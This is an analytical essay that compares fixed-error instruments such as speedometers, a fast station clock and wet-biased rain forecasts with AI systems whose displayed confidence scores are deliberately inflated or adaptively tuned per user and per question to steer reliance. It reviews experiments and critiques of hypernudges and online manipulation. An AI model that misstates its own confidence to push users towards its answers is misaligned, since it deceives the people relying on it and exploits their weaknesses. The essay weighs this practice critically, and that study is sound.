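# Fixed-error instruments and adaptively tuned AI confidence: where the comparison fails

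## Biased gauges and adjusted AI confidence scores

Some measuring instruments show a wrong value on purpose. A car's speedometer may read high but not low, and a few public clocks run fast so that people arrive early. Many AI systems display a figure for how likely an answer is to be right, and a designer can likewise alter that figure before the user sees it, hoping the user will then make better decisions. A defender of this practice can cite the speedometer as a precedent, but whether the precedent holds depends on the details of both displays.

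### The speedometer rule

A speedometer typically counts turns of the driveshaft or the wheels and converts the count into a speed by assuming a tyre size. The speed can be wrong even when the count is exact, because tyres wear down and owners replace them with tyres of another size. The law therefore allows error in one direction only. The international standard is *UN Regulation No 39* (2025), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the common technical rules for vehicles that many countries apply. The current text took effect on 26 September 2025. Australia uses the same limits, which have applied to new vehicles there since June 2006, according to Transport Tasmania, a state road authority.

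Write V1 for the speed on the display and V2 for the true speed. At the speeds used for testing, the two must satisfy:

0 ≤ V1 − V2 ≤ 0.1·V2 + 4 km/h

The quantity in the middle is the *offset*, which is what a display shows minus the value it is supposed to report. The left-hand limit means the offset can't be negative, so the display may not show less than the true speed. The right-hand limit caps the offset at a tenth of the true speed plus 4 km/h. At a true speed of 80 km/h, the cap is 8 + 4 = 12 km/h, so the display may read anything from 80 to 92. At 120 km/h, the cap is 16 km/h, so the display may read anything from 120 to 136.

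Drivers, however, see V1 and want to know V2. Rearranging the upper limit gives V2 ≥ (V1 − 4)/1.1, so when the display reads 80 km/h, the true speed could be anywhere from about 69 to 80 km/h.

| Speed (km/h) | If this is the true speed, the display may read | If this is the displayed speed, the true speed may be |
|--|--|--|
| 40 | 40 to 48 | 32.7 to 40 |
| 80 | 80 to 92 | 69.1 to 80 |
| 120 | 120 to 136 | 105.5 to 120 |

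The regulation therefore sets the direction of the error and a band for its size, rather than one fixed offset. Two models can both comply when one shows the true speed and the other reads 12 km/h high at 80 km/h. The band is slightly wider, with 6 km/h in place of 4, for later checks on cars, buses and lorries from the production line. The manufacturer chooses the margin within the band. Fitzsimons notes in *Tyres change speedo reading* that this margin varies between makers and models and that makers do not disclose it.

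Fitzsimons was reporting on tests of four popular cars at a Sydney racetrack by the NRMA, an Australian motorists' organisation, and the Daily Telegraph newspaper. None of the four speedometers showed the true speed under any condition. They read about 3 km/h high on average, and up to 6 km/h high at 120 km/h. When one car's speedometer showed 50 km/h, the car was doing 44. After a change of tyres, it was doing 48 at the same reading, so the error had fallen from 6 km/h to 2 although nobody had adjusted the gauge. Tyre pressure had a much smaller effect, at most 2.8%.

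Tyre wear raises the reading. As the Australian motoring site carsales explains, factories calibrate for new tyres, and a worn tyre is smaller, so it turns faster at the same road speed. A lawful speedometer can also end up reading low. The regulation's tests use tyres of a type normally fitted to the vehicle, at their normal running pressure. If a car leaves the factory with a margin near zero and its owner then fits larger wheels, the true speed can exceed the displayed one, a risk that the NRMA's Jack Haley raised when the results came out. Four cars are a small sample, but they are enough to show that "the speedometer reads high" covers offsets that differ from car to car. In any one car, the offset at a given speed stays much the same from trip to trip, drifts as the tyres wear and jumps when someone changes them.

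### A clock that runs three minutes fast

The clock on the Balmoral Hotel, above Waverley railway station in Edinburgh, is a purer case of a constant error. It has run three minutes fast since 1902. According to the BBC's *When the clocks go back, this landmark will still be wrong*, railway officials thought the extra minutes would help travellers collect their tickets, reach their carriages and unload their luggage before the whistle blew. The clock shows the correct time only on 31 December, for the countdown to midnight.

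The hotel's owners advertise the clock's error in Rocco Forte Hotels' *The Romantic History of the Balmoral Clock*, and American radio covered it in NHPR's *3 Minutes Less Of 2020* (2020). Travellers who know the clock is set three minutes fast can subtract the difference to get the right time, while those who don't know get to the platform early.

Even this offset is not exact. In *Balmoral Hotel, Edinburgh. The station clock that's always wrong*, Smith of Derby, the clockmakers who maintain the mechanism, quote their job sheet's instruction to set the clock "3-4 mins fast". The clock's error also has a different purpose from the speedometer's. A speedometer's margin allows for variation in tyres and parts, so that drivers who trust the dial don't break the speed limit. The clock's makers could have shown the right time, but they set it fast so that people would hurry.

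### What an AI confidence score reports

An AI confidence score can be a percentage from a classification model, which sorts inputs into categories, or a verbal statement from a large language model that is prompted in the right way (*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*, 2024). *Model confidence* is the system's own estimate of the probability that its answer is right, before any alteration for display. *Displayed confidence* is the number or wording that the user sees.

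The confidence a system displays often differs from its model's confidence for ordinary reasons of presentation. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), a collection of guidelines for designers, recommends translating confidence values into concepts that people already understand. It suggests using categories where a designer must show confidence directly, and generally advises against showing results when low confidence means low quality. A system might therefore display "likely" when its model's confidence is 83%. The user gets a less precise estimate, but nobody has pushed them towards a different belief.

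*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If a system marks 100 answers as 80% likely to be correct and 80 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 65 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A test engineer can check a speedometer against the car's true speed at any moment, but calibration is a property of groups of answers, because a single answer is only right or wrong. One wrong answer marked 80% is no evidence of a fault, since a calibrated system gets 20 of every 100 such answers wrong.

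An offset in the display and poor calibration are therefore separate matters. Suppose the designer of the overconfident system learns of the 65 correct answers and displays 65% wherever the model confidence is 80%. The display now has an offset of −15 points from the model confidence, but it is better calibrated than before. Few people would object to this kind of correction, and it is often needed because neural networks and language models are particularly prone to overconfidence, as Li and Steyvers (2026) point out in *Learning to Trust*. The contested practice is to change a score that is already calibrated, for example by displaying 90% instead of 80% because people who see 90% make better decisions.

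### Why a designer might change the number

*Reliance* is how far a user's decision follows the AI's advice. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), using a definition from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues, calls reliance appropriate when the user accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) describes under-reliance as ignoring correct advice and so missing a chance to do better.

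The data that Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) collected for *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, before they tested an altered display, show clear under-reliance on advice. Participants answered two-choice questions, such as which city a photograph showed, then saw advice and could revise their answers. The "AI" giving the advice was a stand-in built from the averaged answers of earlier participants. Its advice was roughly calibrated, and the researchers told participants that it was right about 80% of the time, but participants moved their answers in only about half of the cases. Their final accuracy on the four tasks was between 73.6% and 77.1%, better than they had managed alone. They would have done better still by copying the advice, which was right between 78.1% and 90.1% of the time, depending on the task. The gap was about 2 points for spotting sarcasm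 and nearly 15 points for placing paintings in their period. Some of the unmoved answers were not mistakes, since a person who already agrees with the advice has little reason to shift.

People also do not take the displayed confidence score at face value. Li and Steyvers had 200 participants judge, over 50 rounds, whether an AI's answer was correct, and fitted a model to their choices. They estimated from the model that participants initially treated a displayed 50% as if the AI were right about 65% of the time. Based on the model's average starting values, the display would have to show about 30% for a new user to believe the AI had a 50% chance of being right.

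But raising the number does not always help. In a study of decision support for breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), low displayed confidence reduced clinicians' trust in the system and their agreement with it, and made them take longer. High displayed confidence raised trust slightly but lowered performance by a small but statistically significant amount, probably because of over-reliance. Lowering the number also has a drawback. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that hedged wording made users more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike, so they accepted fewer answers without becoming more accurate.

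A designer may conclude from these results that no single shift suits everybody. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) offers some support for that. Participants in one of its studies rated their confidence in their own first answer on a five-point scale before seeing the AI's prediction. In the trials analyzed, those at the lowest confidence level then adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those at the highest. The analysis was exploratory, and people are sometimes confident because they are right, so the drop is not in itself an error. But it does mean that the same advice influences hesitant users much more than confident ones, and that its influence on a single user varies from question to question.

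### Fixed, personalised and case-by-case adjustment

The ways designers can alter a displayed score differ a good deal in how they treat users and cases. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

A *fixed adjustment* is one unchanging rule that converts every model confidence into a displayed confidence, the same for all users and all cases. For example, the rule might display the value halfway between the model confidence and 100%. A model confidence of 60% then appears as 80%, and 80% appears as 90%. A user who knows the rule can work backwards. A displayed 90% is 10 points below 100%, so the model confidence was 20 points below, or 80%. Vodrahalli and colleagues used a fixed adjustment with a different formula in their experiment.

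An *adaptive adjustment* depends on the user, the case or the history of use, or changes because the designer re-tunes it. For example, a designer might display a model confidence of 70% as 80% in March, then as 75% in June after studying three months of decisions. This adjustment is adaptive even though the same one applies to every user on any given day.

A *personalised adjustment* is an adaptive adjustment that differs between users but may be constant for any one of them. Suppose Ana tends to follow the AI too readily and Ben tends to ignore it. The system takes 10 points off every score that Ana sees and adds 10 points to every score that Ben sees. When the model's confidence in an answer is 70%, Ana sees 60% and Ben sees 80%. Each display is off by a constant amount, like the Balmoral clock, but the amount is different for each user.

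A *case-by-case adjustment* can differ between two cases with the same model confidence, even for one user. Suppose Ben has two questions, and the model confidence is 70% on both. On the first, he is strongly attached to an answer that the AI contradicts, so the system displays 90% to make him reconsider. On the second, he has no view and would accept almost any answer, so the system displays 60% to keep him from accepting the AI's too quickly. Vodrahalli and colleagues worked through a theoretical example in which the best number to show depends on both the user's first answer and the AI's, but they did not test such a display on people.

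All of these displays deliberately differ from the model's confidence, just as the Balmoral clock differs from the actual time and most speedometers differ from the car's actual speed. This similarity doesn't justify adjusting confidence scores, because nobody accepts a gauge merely because it is wrong. The law sets the direction and limit of a speedometer's error, and an approval authority checks it. The clock's error is public, nearly constant and easy to subtract. Whether the comparison supports adjusted confidence scores depends on which of these features made the errors acceptable and whether the scores share them.

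## The case that adjusted confidence is like a speedometer that reads high

A defender of adjusted scores can argue that designers should judge a display by the decisions people make with it. The speedometer rule gives up some accuracy so that drivers who trust the dial don't speed. Similarly, if people ignore good advice when a system displays 70% confidence and take it when the system displays 80%, then 80% is the better display, as long as the adjustment rule is constant and errs in the direction that does less harm.

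No published author seems to have compared AI confidence to a speedometer in this way. The argument is a reconstruction from research on how people use advice, including evidence that an accurate score isn't enough. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and reports that showing a model's confidence helps people judge when to trust it, but does not by itself improve the decisions they reach together. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives one reason from theoretical work by Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez, which is that the user may have information the AI lacks. A score can be calibrated across all patients with similar scans and still be wrong for those whom a doctor has examined and found unwell. A score calibrated to the AI's own inputs is therefore not guaranteed to be the most useful one, but this doesn't mean a higher score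 would be more useful. The theory's remedy is to take account of the user's confidence.

### How the display rule was built

The method for choosing a better number comes from Vodrahalli and colleagues. Their four tasks, each with 32 questions, covered paintings, city photographs, sarcasm in Reddit comments and income levels in census data. Participants marked their answer and confidence together on a sliding scale, and the advice appeared as a marker on the same scale.

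The researchers used these responses to build a model of how people take advice. Its first stage estimates the chance that a person will change their answer, and its second stage estimates how far they will move it if they do. Both stages are small neural networks with 12 inputs, including the person's initial confidence, the confidence of the advice, whether the two agree, and personal details such as age and education. The model predicted behaviour fairly well on data held back from its training. When the first stage was given one case where the person changed their answer and one where they didn't, it assigned the higher chance to the case with the change more than 81% of the time. The second stage explained 73% of the variation in how far people moved their answers.

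The researchers then searched for the display rule that would produce the best final answers from these simulated people. They considered rules of one form:

g(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−sign(A)(α|A| + β)))

Here A is the log-odds of the advice, the natural logarithm of the first answer's probability divided by the second's. A is positive when the AI favours the first answer, negative when the AI favours the second, and zero at 50%. The sign(A) term keeps the recommended answer the same, so the rule can change only how confident the advice looks. α sets how steeply displayed confidence rises with model confidence, and β sets the minimum displayed confidence. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the model confidence unaltered. The search chose the α and β with the lowest expected logistic loss, a penalty that is heaviest when a person is confident and wrong.

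The best β was large, so the display jumps well above 50% as soon as the AI leans either way. The researchers read this as a sign that people make little use of advice below a certain level of confidence. *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022), a news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes the same pattern. Participants changed their answers far more often when the advice showed 80 to 90% confidence than when it showed 60 to 70%.

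### Reading the rule as a gauge

With α = β = 1, the rule adds 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. A model confidence of 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, becomes about 80%, or odds of about 4.1 to 1.

| Model confidence | Odds before | Odds after | Displayed confidence | Offset (points) |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 4.1 to 1 | 80% | +20 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 | 86% | +16 |
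| 80% | 4 to 1 | 10.9 to 1 | 92% | +12 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 51.6 to 1 | 98% | +3 |

These values are only an illustration. In Stanford HAI's example, the altered display turned 70% into 80%, a milder change.

The rule resembles a gauge in that it is the same for everyone. Personal details went into the model of human behaviour, but the finished rule needs only the AI's confidence. It is also an *invertible rule*, one that never gives two different inputs the same output, so anyone who knows it can recover the original value. A user who sees 92% and knows that α = β = 1 can convert it to odds of about 11 to 1, divide by 2.72 and get back to 4 to 1, or 80%. A driver who knew a speedometer's exact error could likewise work out the true speed. An answer with a higher model confidence also always gets a higher displayed confidence.

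A speedometer's permitted error grows with speed, but the offset in the table falls from 20 points at 60% to 3 at 95%, so the display exaggerates most when the AI is least sure. The AI's advice is most often wrong in these cases, though a defender can reply that people are also most likely to ignore it then.

### What the altered scores did

To test the rule on people, Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 new American participants for each of the four tasks and randomly gave each person either the original scores or the altered ones. In nearly all the tasks, people who saw the altered scores had higher final accuracy and more confidence in the right answer. Stanford HAI puts the accuracy gain at about 2% to 6%, depending on the task.

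The researchers then tried the rule, which they had fitted to American data, on British participants, again with 50 people per task. They used only the painting and city tasks, in which the AI was most accurate.

| Task (British participants) | Accuracy of the AI's advice | Change in final accuracy with altered scores |
|--|--|--|
| Paintings | 90% | +8.5 points |
| Cities | 87% | +1.7 points |
| Both | 89% | +5.2 points |

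With the American and British data combined, the gain in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.009). The results for single tasks are less certain because only about 25 people saw each version of a task, and the gain for paintings was five times the gain for cities even though the AI was about equally accurate in both.

The direction of the error was safe in these tasks because the AI was usually more accurate than the people it advised. In the earlier data, participants working alone were right between 64% and 73% of the time, less often than the advice on every task. Pushing them towards the AI therefore helped more often than it hurt. In the researchers' simulations, the predicted gain in accuracy shrank as the advice became less accurate, from 3.1 points when the advice was right 85% of the time to 1.9 points at 79% and 0.7 at 75%.

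In one of the paper's theoretical examples, a user follows the AI only when its confidence exceeds their own by at least 10 points. Suppose that Carla is 65% sure of each of her answers to 100 questions, the AI is 70% sure of its own, and both are calibrated. Carla would get 65 right by keeping her answers and 70 right by following the AI, but a display of 70% is only 5 points above her own confidence, so she keeps her answers. If the rule in the table raises the display to 86%, she follows the AI and gains five correct answers. Now suppose that Dan is 75% sure and also calibrated. The 86% display is 11 points above his confidence, so he follows the AI too and falls from 75 right answers to 70. A fixed rule shows Carla and Dan the same number, so it improves overall accuracy only if there are enough people like Carla.

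The experiment also left out much of what happens in ordinary use. Participants got no *outcome feedback* on whether the AI had been right, so they had little chance to discover that its 90% answers were right less than 90% of the time. The researchers did not test experts, such as clinicians making clinical decisions, and they assumed that people's response to the AI would not change during the study.

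An experiment in the paper's appendix poses a problem for the comparison with a gauge. The researchers divided 100 people doing the painting task into four groups. One group saw the original scores and another saw scores altered by the fitted rule. For the other two groups, the marker was always on the side of the AI's answer at a fixed distance from the middle of the scale, either 95% of the way to the end or halfway, so it carried no information about confidence. After an adjustment for differences in people's first answers, advice raised accuracy by 19.0 points with the original scores, 28.5 with the fitted rule, 29.1 with the marker fixed at 95%, and 26.5 with it fixed at halfway.

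Constant high confidence worked about as well as the carefully fitted rule, though nobody would defend a speedometer that read 120 km/h at every speed. The result suggests that much of the benefit on this task came from pushing people towards the AI, whether or not the number told them anything. The groups had only 23 to 28 people each, so small differences between them mean little, and the researchers still preferred the fitted rule because it got people to move their answers more often.

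Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and describe their methods as "not currently suitable for practical use". They argue that deployment would need an accurate model of human behaviour, and that a designer with perfect knowledge of one individual could correct for that person's biases, which would no longer be a fixed adjustment.

James Zou, the paper's senior author, defended adjusted confidence in the Stanford HAI article. He said an overconfident AI could talk someone into a mistake, but that such errors are inevitable because a fallible human makes the final decision. He also said calibrated advice can't prevent bad outcomes if people ignore it. The second point is good, but the first is weaker because the designer has altered a number on which the human's decision depends.

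A better defence, drawn from the speedometer comparison, is to publish the rule so that anyone who wants the model confidence can work it out. But a user who does so is back to the calibrated 70% that people tended to ignore, so the adjustment helps most when users don't undo it. Li and Steyvers argue that if people learn to correct for skewed scores, designers can tolerate more miscalibration without making decisions worse. That correction would make a skewed score harmless, but it would also remove the reason for skewing it.

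### Rain forecasts with a wet bias

A confidence score reports a probability rather than a speed, so the closest precedent may be the "wet bias" in weather forecasts, the habit of announcing a higher chance of rain than the evidence supports. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked about 169,000 forecasts from the channel's website, covering 42 places over 14 months, against rainfall records. They recorded the forecasts daily because the channel did not archive them.

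When the channel forecast a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time, and 20% was the most common same-day forecast in the data. Same-day forecasts of 40% to 90% were well calibrated. Averaged over all levels, same-day forecasts were 5.2 percentage points too high.

Nate Silver, the statistician and forecaster, presents the bias as deliberate in a New York Times article reproduced as *the weatherman is not a moron* (2012) on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog. He argues that people don't mind if forecast rain never comes, but they blame the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic. This is the speedometer's logic applied to a probability, since carrying an umbrella for nothing is better than getting soaked. The motive is more mixed, though, because the bias also protects the forecaster's reputation. Silver is a little more cautious in a passage from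 his book *The Signal and the Noise*, quoted by a reader on the economics website Econlib, where he calls most commercial forecasts biased, "probably deliberately so".

Bickel and Kim offered a more mundane explanation, that the bias "could be a by-product" of the channel's forecasting software. Forecasters did not set the percentages directly. They changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and the software made the smallest adjustment to the underlying figures that fit the new description. Any chance of rain up to 29% counted as a dry forecast, and the software seemed to treat all dry forecasts as nearly the same. Both accounts draw on Bruce Rose, who explained the forecasting process to Bickel and Kim and whom Silver quotes as a former vice president of the channel. Both may be partly right, since a company can find an accidental bias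 convenient and leave it alone.

The bias also varied by season. Same-day forecasts were 8.6 points too high on average from April to September, but only 2.9 points too high in the cooler months, so a viewer could not have corrected every forecast by subtracting the same amount.

The bias also changed over time. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts made between November 2008 and October 2010. By then, The Weather Channel's forecasts for one to nine days ahead were on average about one percentage point too low. Its next-day forecasts were still 3.2 points too high in the cool season, while those of the government's National Weather Service were 1.7 points too low. The study did not cover same-day forecasts, which had earlier shown one of the largest biases, and an average near zero can hide errors in opposite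 directions. The rain forecasts are a real example of a published probability biased towards the less harmful mistake. They are weaker evidence that someone chose the bias for the public's benefit, or that the public would have accepted it if asked.

### When a distorted score does harm

Critics can point to an experiment in which miscalibrated confidence removed almost all the benefit of advice. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labeled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated confidence but by only 2 points on those with miscalibrated confidence, and the margin of error for the 2-point gain included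 zero.

The two experiments distorted different things, so these numbers don't refute Vodrahalli and colleagues, although they appear to. Fregosi and colleagues counted a suggestion as calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence (8 of the 20 puzzles), and as miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence (7 puzzles). The other five had moderate confidence. On the miscalibrated puzzles, the confidence label was misleading every time, so a participant who trusted it would have accepted the bad advice and rejected the good.

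Under the rule in the table, inflation turns 60% into 80% and 80% into 92%, so the answers more likely to be right still have the higher scores. The Italian team also judged calibration answer by answer, so a wrong answer labelled "high" would count as miscalibrated, even though a calibrated system is expected to make some of these mistakes. The experiment therefore compared puzzles on which confidence was a good guide with puzzles on which it was a bad one. The two sets contained different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order, which the researchers list among the study's limitations.

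The results do show that people respond strongly to stated confidence, which supports both sides. Fregosi and colleagues measured how often participants with a wrong first answer rejected correct advice rather than accepting it, on an index where 1 means they did both equally often. The index was 0.53 when the AI was highly confident and 5.96 when it was only slightly confident. Participants therefore mostly rejected correct advice given with low confidence, as the case for inflated scores predicts. But they were also more likely to give up a right answer to follow wrong advice when the AI was highly confident, with a similar index at 0.46 for high confidence and 0.14 for low. Inflating scores would therefore make more wrong answers persuasive. Of every 100 answers with a calibrated model confidence of 60%, 40 are wrong, and the rule in the table would display all 40 at 80%.

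Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right and which mistake its users tend to make. In the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, the advice was mostly right and people used too little of it, so a general push towards the AI made sense. The simulated AI in the puzzle study was right exactly half the time. That was better than the score of about 26% that people managed alone in a pilot study, but participants still needed the labels to work out which suggestions to reject. Fregosi and colleagues did not test a uniform increase in confidence. They conclude that distorting confidence may be a useful nudge in simple settings and may harm decisions when users can't see that confidence no longer matches correctness.

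The idea of a safe direction is therefore harder to apply to AI confidence than the idea of a fixed error. A speedometer that reads high encourages drivers to slow down in any car, but a high confidence score encourages people to follow the AI, which is safe only where following it leads to better results than the alternative. The clinicians in the breast cancer study described earlier performed slightly worse when the system displayed high confidence. A designer who wants a score that errs on the safe side has to find out which direction is safe for each task and each group of users, and check again whenever the AI or its users improve.

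## The case that adaptive tuning breaks the comparison

A designer could let software decide, for each user and each question, which way to move the confidence score and how far, instead of looking for one direction that is safe for everybody. A critic can accept the speedometer as a precedent for a fixed adjustment and still reject this kind. The critic argues that people can live with a wrong reading when it is wrong in the same way for everyone who looks at the dial, and adaptive tuning makes the error vary from user to user. This argument borrows from legal and philosophical writing on nudges and online influence, which was not about confidence scores.

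### How an adaptive display would choose a number

The software would work in a loop:

1. Record the user's own answer and how sure they are of it.
2. Estimate how likely this user is to follow the AI at each confidence level the system could display.
3. Estimate how likely the AI and the user each are to be right on this question.
4. Display the value that leads to the best expected decision.
5. Observe what the user does and, if the outcome becomes known, who was right. Then update the estimates for the next question.

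Vodrahalli and colleagues supply the mathematics for the middle steps in a theoretical part of their paper. In their simplified model, a user either keeps their first answer and their confidence in it, or adopts the AI's answer with exactly the confidence displayed. If the system displays a confidence of *a*, the expected penalty is:

(1 − p(a)) · L(own) + p(a) · L(a)

Here p(a) is the probability that the user follows the AI when the display shows *a*. L(own) is the expected logistic loss if the user keeps their own answer, and L(a) is the expected loss if they follow the AI. The best value to display is the *a* with the lowest total.

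The only reason to alter a calibrated AI's confidence score before displaying it is that users react to the number. If p(a) were the same at every value of *a*, the unaltered score would be the best display, because logistic loss is lowest when stated confidence matches how often the AI is right.

Carla, from the earlier example, is 65% sure of her answer and follows the AI only when its displayed confidence is more than 10 points above her own. Suppose Emil is 75% sure but defers easily, so he follows the AI whenever it displays more than 65%. The AI is 70% sure, and all three are calibrated. The penalties follow from the formula.

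| Displayed confidence | Carla | Carla's expected penalty | Emil | Emil's expected penalty |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 64% | keeps her answer | 0.647 | keeps his answer | 0.562 |
| 70% (unaltered) | keeps her answer | 0.647 | follows the AI | 0.611 |
| 76% | follows the AI | 0.620 | follows the AI | 0.620 |
| 86% | follows the AI | 0.695 | follows the AI | 0.695 |

No fixed rule gives both Carla and Emil their best number, because Carla does best with a display just above 75% and Emil with one of 65% or less. At 86%, Carla gets more answers right than she would alone, but she is so overconfident in them that her penalty is higher than if she had ignored the AI. A gentler fixed rule could have worked for both Carla and Dan, since 76% is enough to sway her but not him.

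The best number to display also changes between questions for the same person. If Carla is 55% sure of her next answer, an unaltered 70% is enough to change her mind, and the offset should be zero. If she is 65% sure, the offset should be about 6 points, even though the model is 70% confident both times. The paper's example adds a user who misjudges their own ability and is right only 64% of the time when 80% sure of one of the two answers. If this user also wants a 10-point margin, an AI that is 80% sure has to display more than 90% to change their mind.

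These calculations assume that the designer knows exactly how each user reacts and how often each party is right. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that nobody can model any individual perfectly, and they leave a method that allows for errors in the user model to future work. Their model also has no updating step.

### Systems that adapt to the user

Researchers have built and tested parts of this loop. The three systems described here leave the AI's stated confidence unchanged but change what else the user sees, or when the user sees it.

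*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) estimated whether the user was right. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year from five facts, such as age, occupation and working hours. After each participant had judged 20 cases alone, software converted their answers into if-then rules, which the participant could correct. For a new case, the software applied those rules to the ten most similar cases with known incomes and calculated how often the rules were right. A near-identical case counted as 100% if the rules got it right and 0% if they got it wrong. For less similar cases, these values moved toward 50%, reaching 75% and 25% at a distance of 2 on the study's scale.

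In a test with 30 people, the rules predicted 80.7% of participants' later answers. The choice of whom to trust matters when only the person or only the AI is right. In those cases, the estimates favoured whichever was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the simpler method of trusting the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%.

The main experiment, with 289 people, compared three ways of using the estimate. The first showed two dials, one with the user's estimated chance of being right and the other with the AI's unaltered confidence. The second made users who were more likely than the AI to be right answer before seeing its advice. The third hid the AI's answer from those users and showed them only an explanation of the factors behind it.

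| What the user saw | Final accuracy | Compared with AI confidence alone |
|--|--|--|
| AI's answer and confidence alone | 72.0% | – |
| Both estimates on dials | 75.8% | p = 0.078 |
| Order changed by case | 76.7% | p = 0.027 |
| AI's answer sometimes hidden | 75.4% | p = 0.078 |

Only the change of order was statistically significantly better by the usual standard. The dials did almost as well while openly showing users the software's estimate of their ability. About 23% of users doubted the estimate, including one who objected that the AI "did not actually know about me", and 25% ignored it.

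Ma and colleagues nevertheless recommend conveying such estimates implicitly, through the design of the decision process, because exact percentages make the estimates look more certain than they are. They describe using anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first opinion they see, to raise trust when the AI is the better judge. They also propose, but did not test, varying how the estimate is worded. To encourage trust, a system could say, for example, that the AI has a 75% chance of being right, and otherwise that it has a 25% chance of being wrong. Both wordings give the same estimate, so the choice between them would change only how people respond to it.

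Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) aimed to follow a user's behaviour over time in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*. Participants in a simulated military mission searched 15 buildings, half of which were likely to contain gunmen. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. A robot that was right 70% of the time recommended which armour to wear. It could give the recommendation alone, with a sensor reading, or with the reading and seven thermal images.

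The software inferred participants' trust from whether they took the robot's advice, and their mental workload from how long they took to respond. It used these estimates to decide how much detail to show next. Its model, fitted to data from 196 people, starts with an 87% probability that a new participant trusts the robot. It estimates that a participant who trusts the robot rejects its advice only about 2% of the time, while one who doesn't rejects it nearly always. By Bayes' rule, a single rejection therefore cuts the probability of trust from 87% to about 13%, before any allowance for how trust shifts between buildings. But the robot was wrong 30% of the time, so a participant might also reject its advice after spotting a mistake in the thermal images, and the model would treat that as distrust too.

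The adaptive versions fell between constant high detail and constant low detail in both decision quality and speed. Constant high detail produced the best decisions but also the slowest. The adaptive system let a designer trade decision quality against speed, but a designer who cared only about good decisions would have done better by always showing high detail.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, trained a policy that shows an AI's prediction only where seeing it should reduce people's errors. They estimated the effect by comparing people who judged a case with the prediction to others who judged it without. If 30% of people misjudge an email unaided and 20% misjudge it with the prediction, showing it lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points. If the prediction raises the error rate instead, the policy withholds it.

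Withholding support can improve accuracy. In their data on spotting fraudulent emails, showing support every time lowered accuracy from about 79% to 76%, while the policy reached about 81% when it could show support for up to 30% of emails. The researchers then compared the policy with letting people request support themselves, in two studies with 545 participants in total. Accuracy on noisy images was significantly higher with the policy (80%) than with self-selection (77%), but the difference on emails (82% and 83%) was not significant. In the email study, participants followed the support 85% of the time when the policy supplied it, while those who had requested it followed it 96% of the time on the same items.

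The policy varies by case but not by person, because it predicts how an average user will respond. Giacchetta and colleagues also cite a method by Bhatt and colleagues for learning personalised policies for showing support. An adaptive confidence score would use the same kinds of estimate to adjust the number itself.

### Hypernudges and hidden influence

A nudge, as Thaler and Sunstein define it, changes how choices are presented in a way that predictably alters people's behavior, without forbidding anything or significantly changing the financial incentives. Their standard example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argues that software that uses large amounts of data makes nudges far more powerful, because it can keep adjusting them to each person.

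Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Drivers can ignore either one, but the hump is the same for everybody, even ambulances, while Google Maps recalculates its directions from live data about the car and the roads. Yeung calls this kind of system a *hypernudge*. It changes in response to the user's behaviour and to trends across all users, and it sends data back to its designers.

Like the speed hump, a fixed adjustment to a confidence score affects everyone. A display of 86% influences both Dan and Carla, although only Carla benefits. Yeung accepts that data-driven nudges avoid this bluntness, but she objects to the power they give their designers and to the difficulty of seeing how they work. Her example of Google Maps also suggests that constant change alone does not make a display objectionable, since few drivers would mind a new route around a traffic jam. But Google Maps adapts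 mainly to road conditions, whereas an adaptive confidence score would adapt to its reader's weaknesses.

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses to steer their decisions towards the manipulator's ends. They distinguish it from persuasion, which appeals openly to a person's judgment, and from coercion, which removes acceptable options. They argue that digital platforms make manipulation easier because they can learn each user's vulnerabilities, adapt to them, and reach huge numbers of people.

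In one of their cases, Uber drivers who tried to stop work might see the message "you're $10 away from making $330!" The figure could be correct, but the target was arbitrary, and the app displayed it because people dislike stopping just short of a goal. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation does not require false beliefs, so on their account a designer could not defend a display merely by showing that its figure was accurate.

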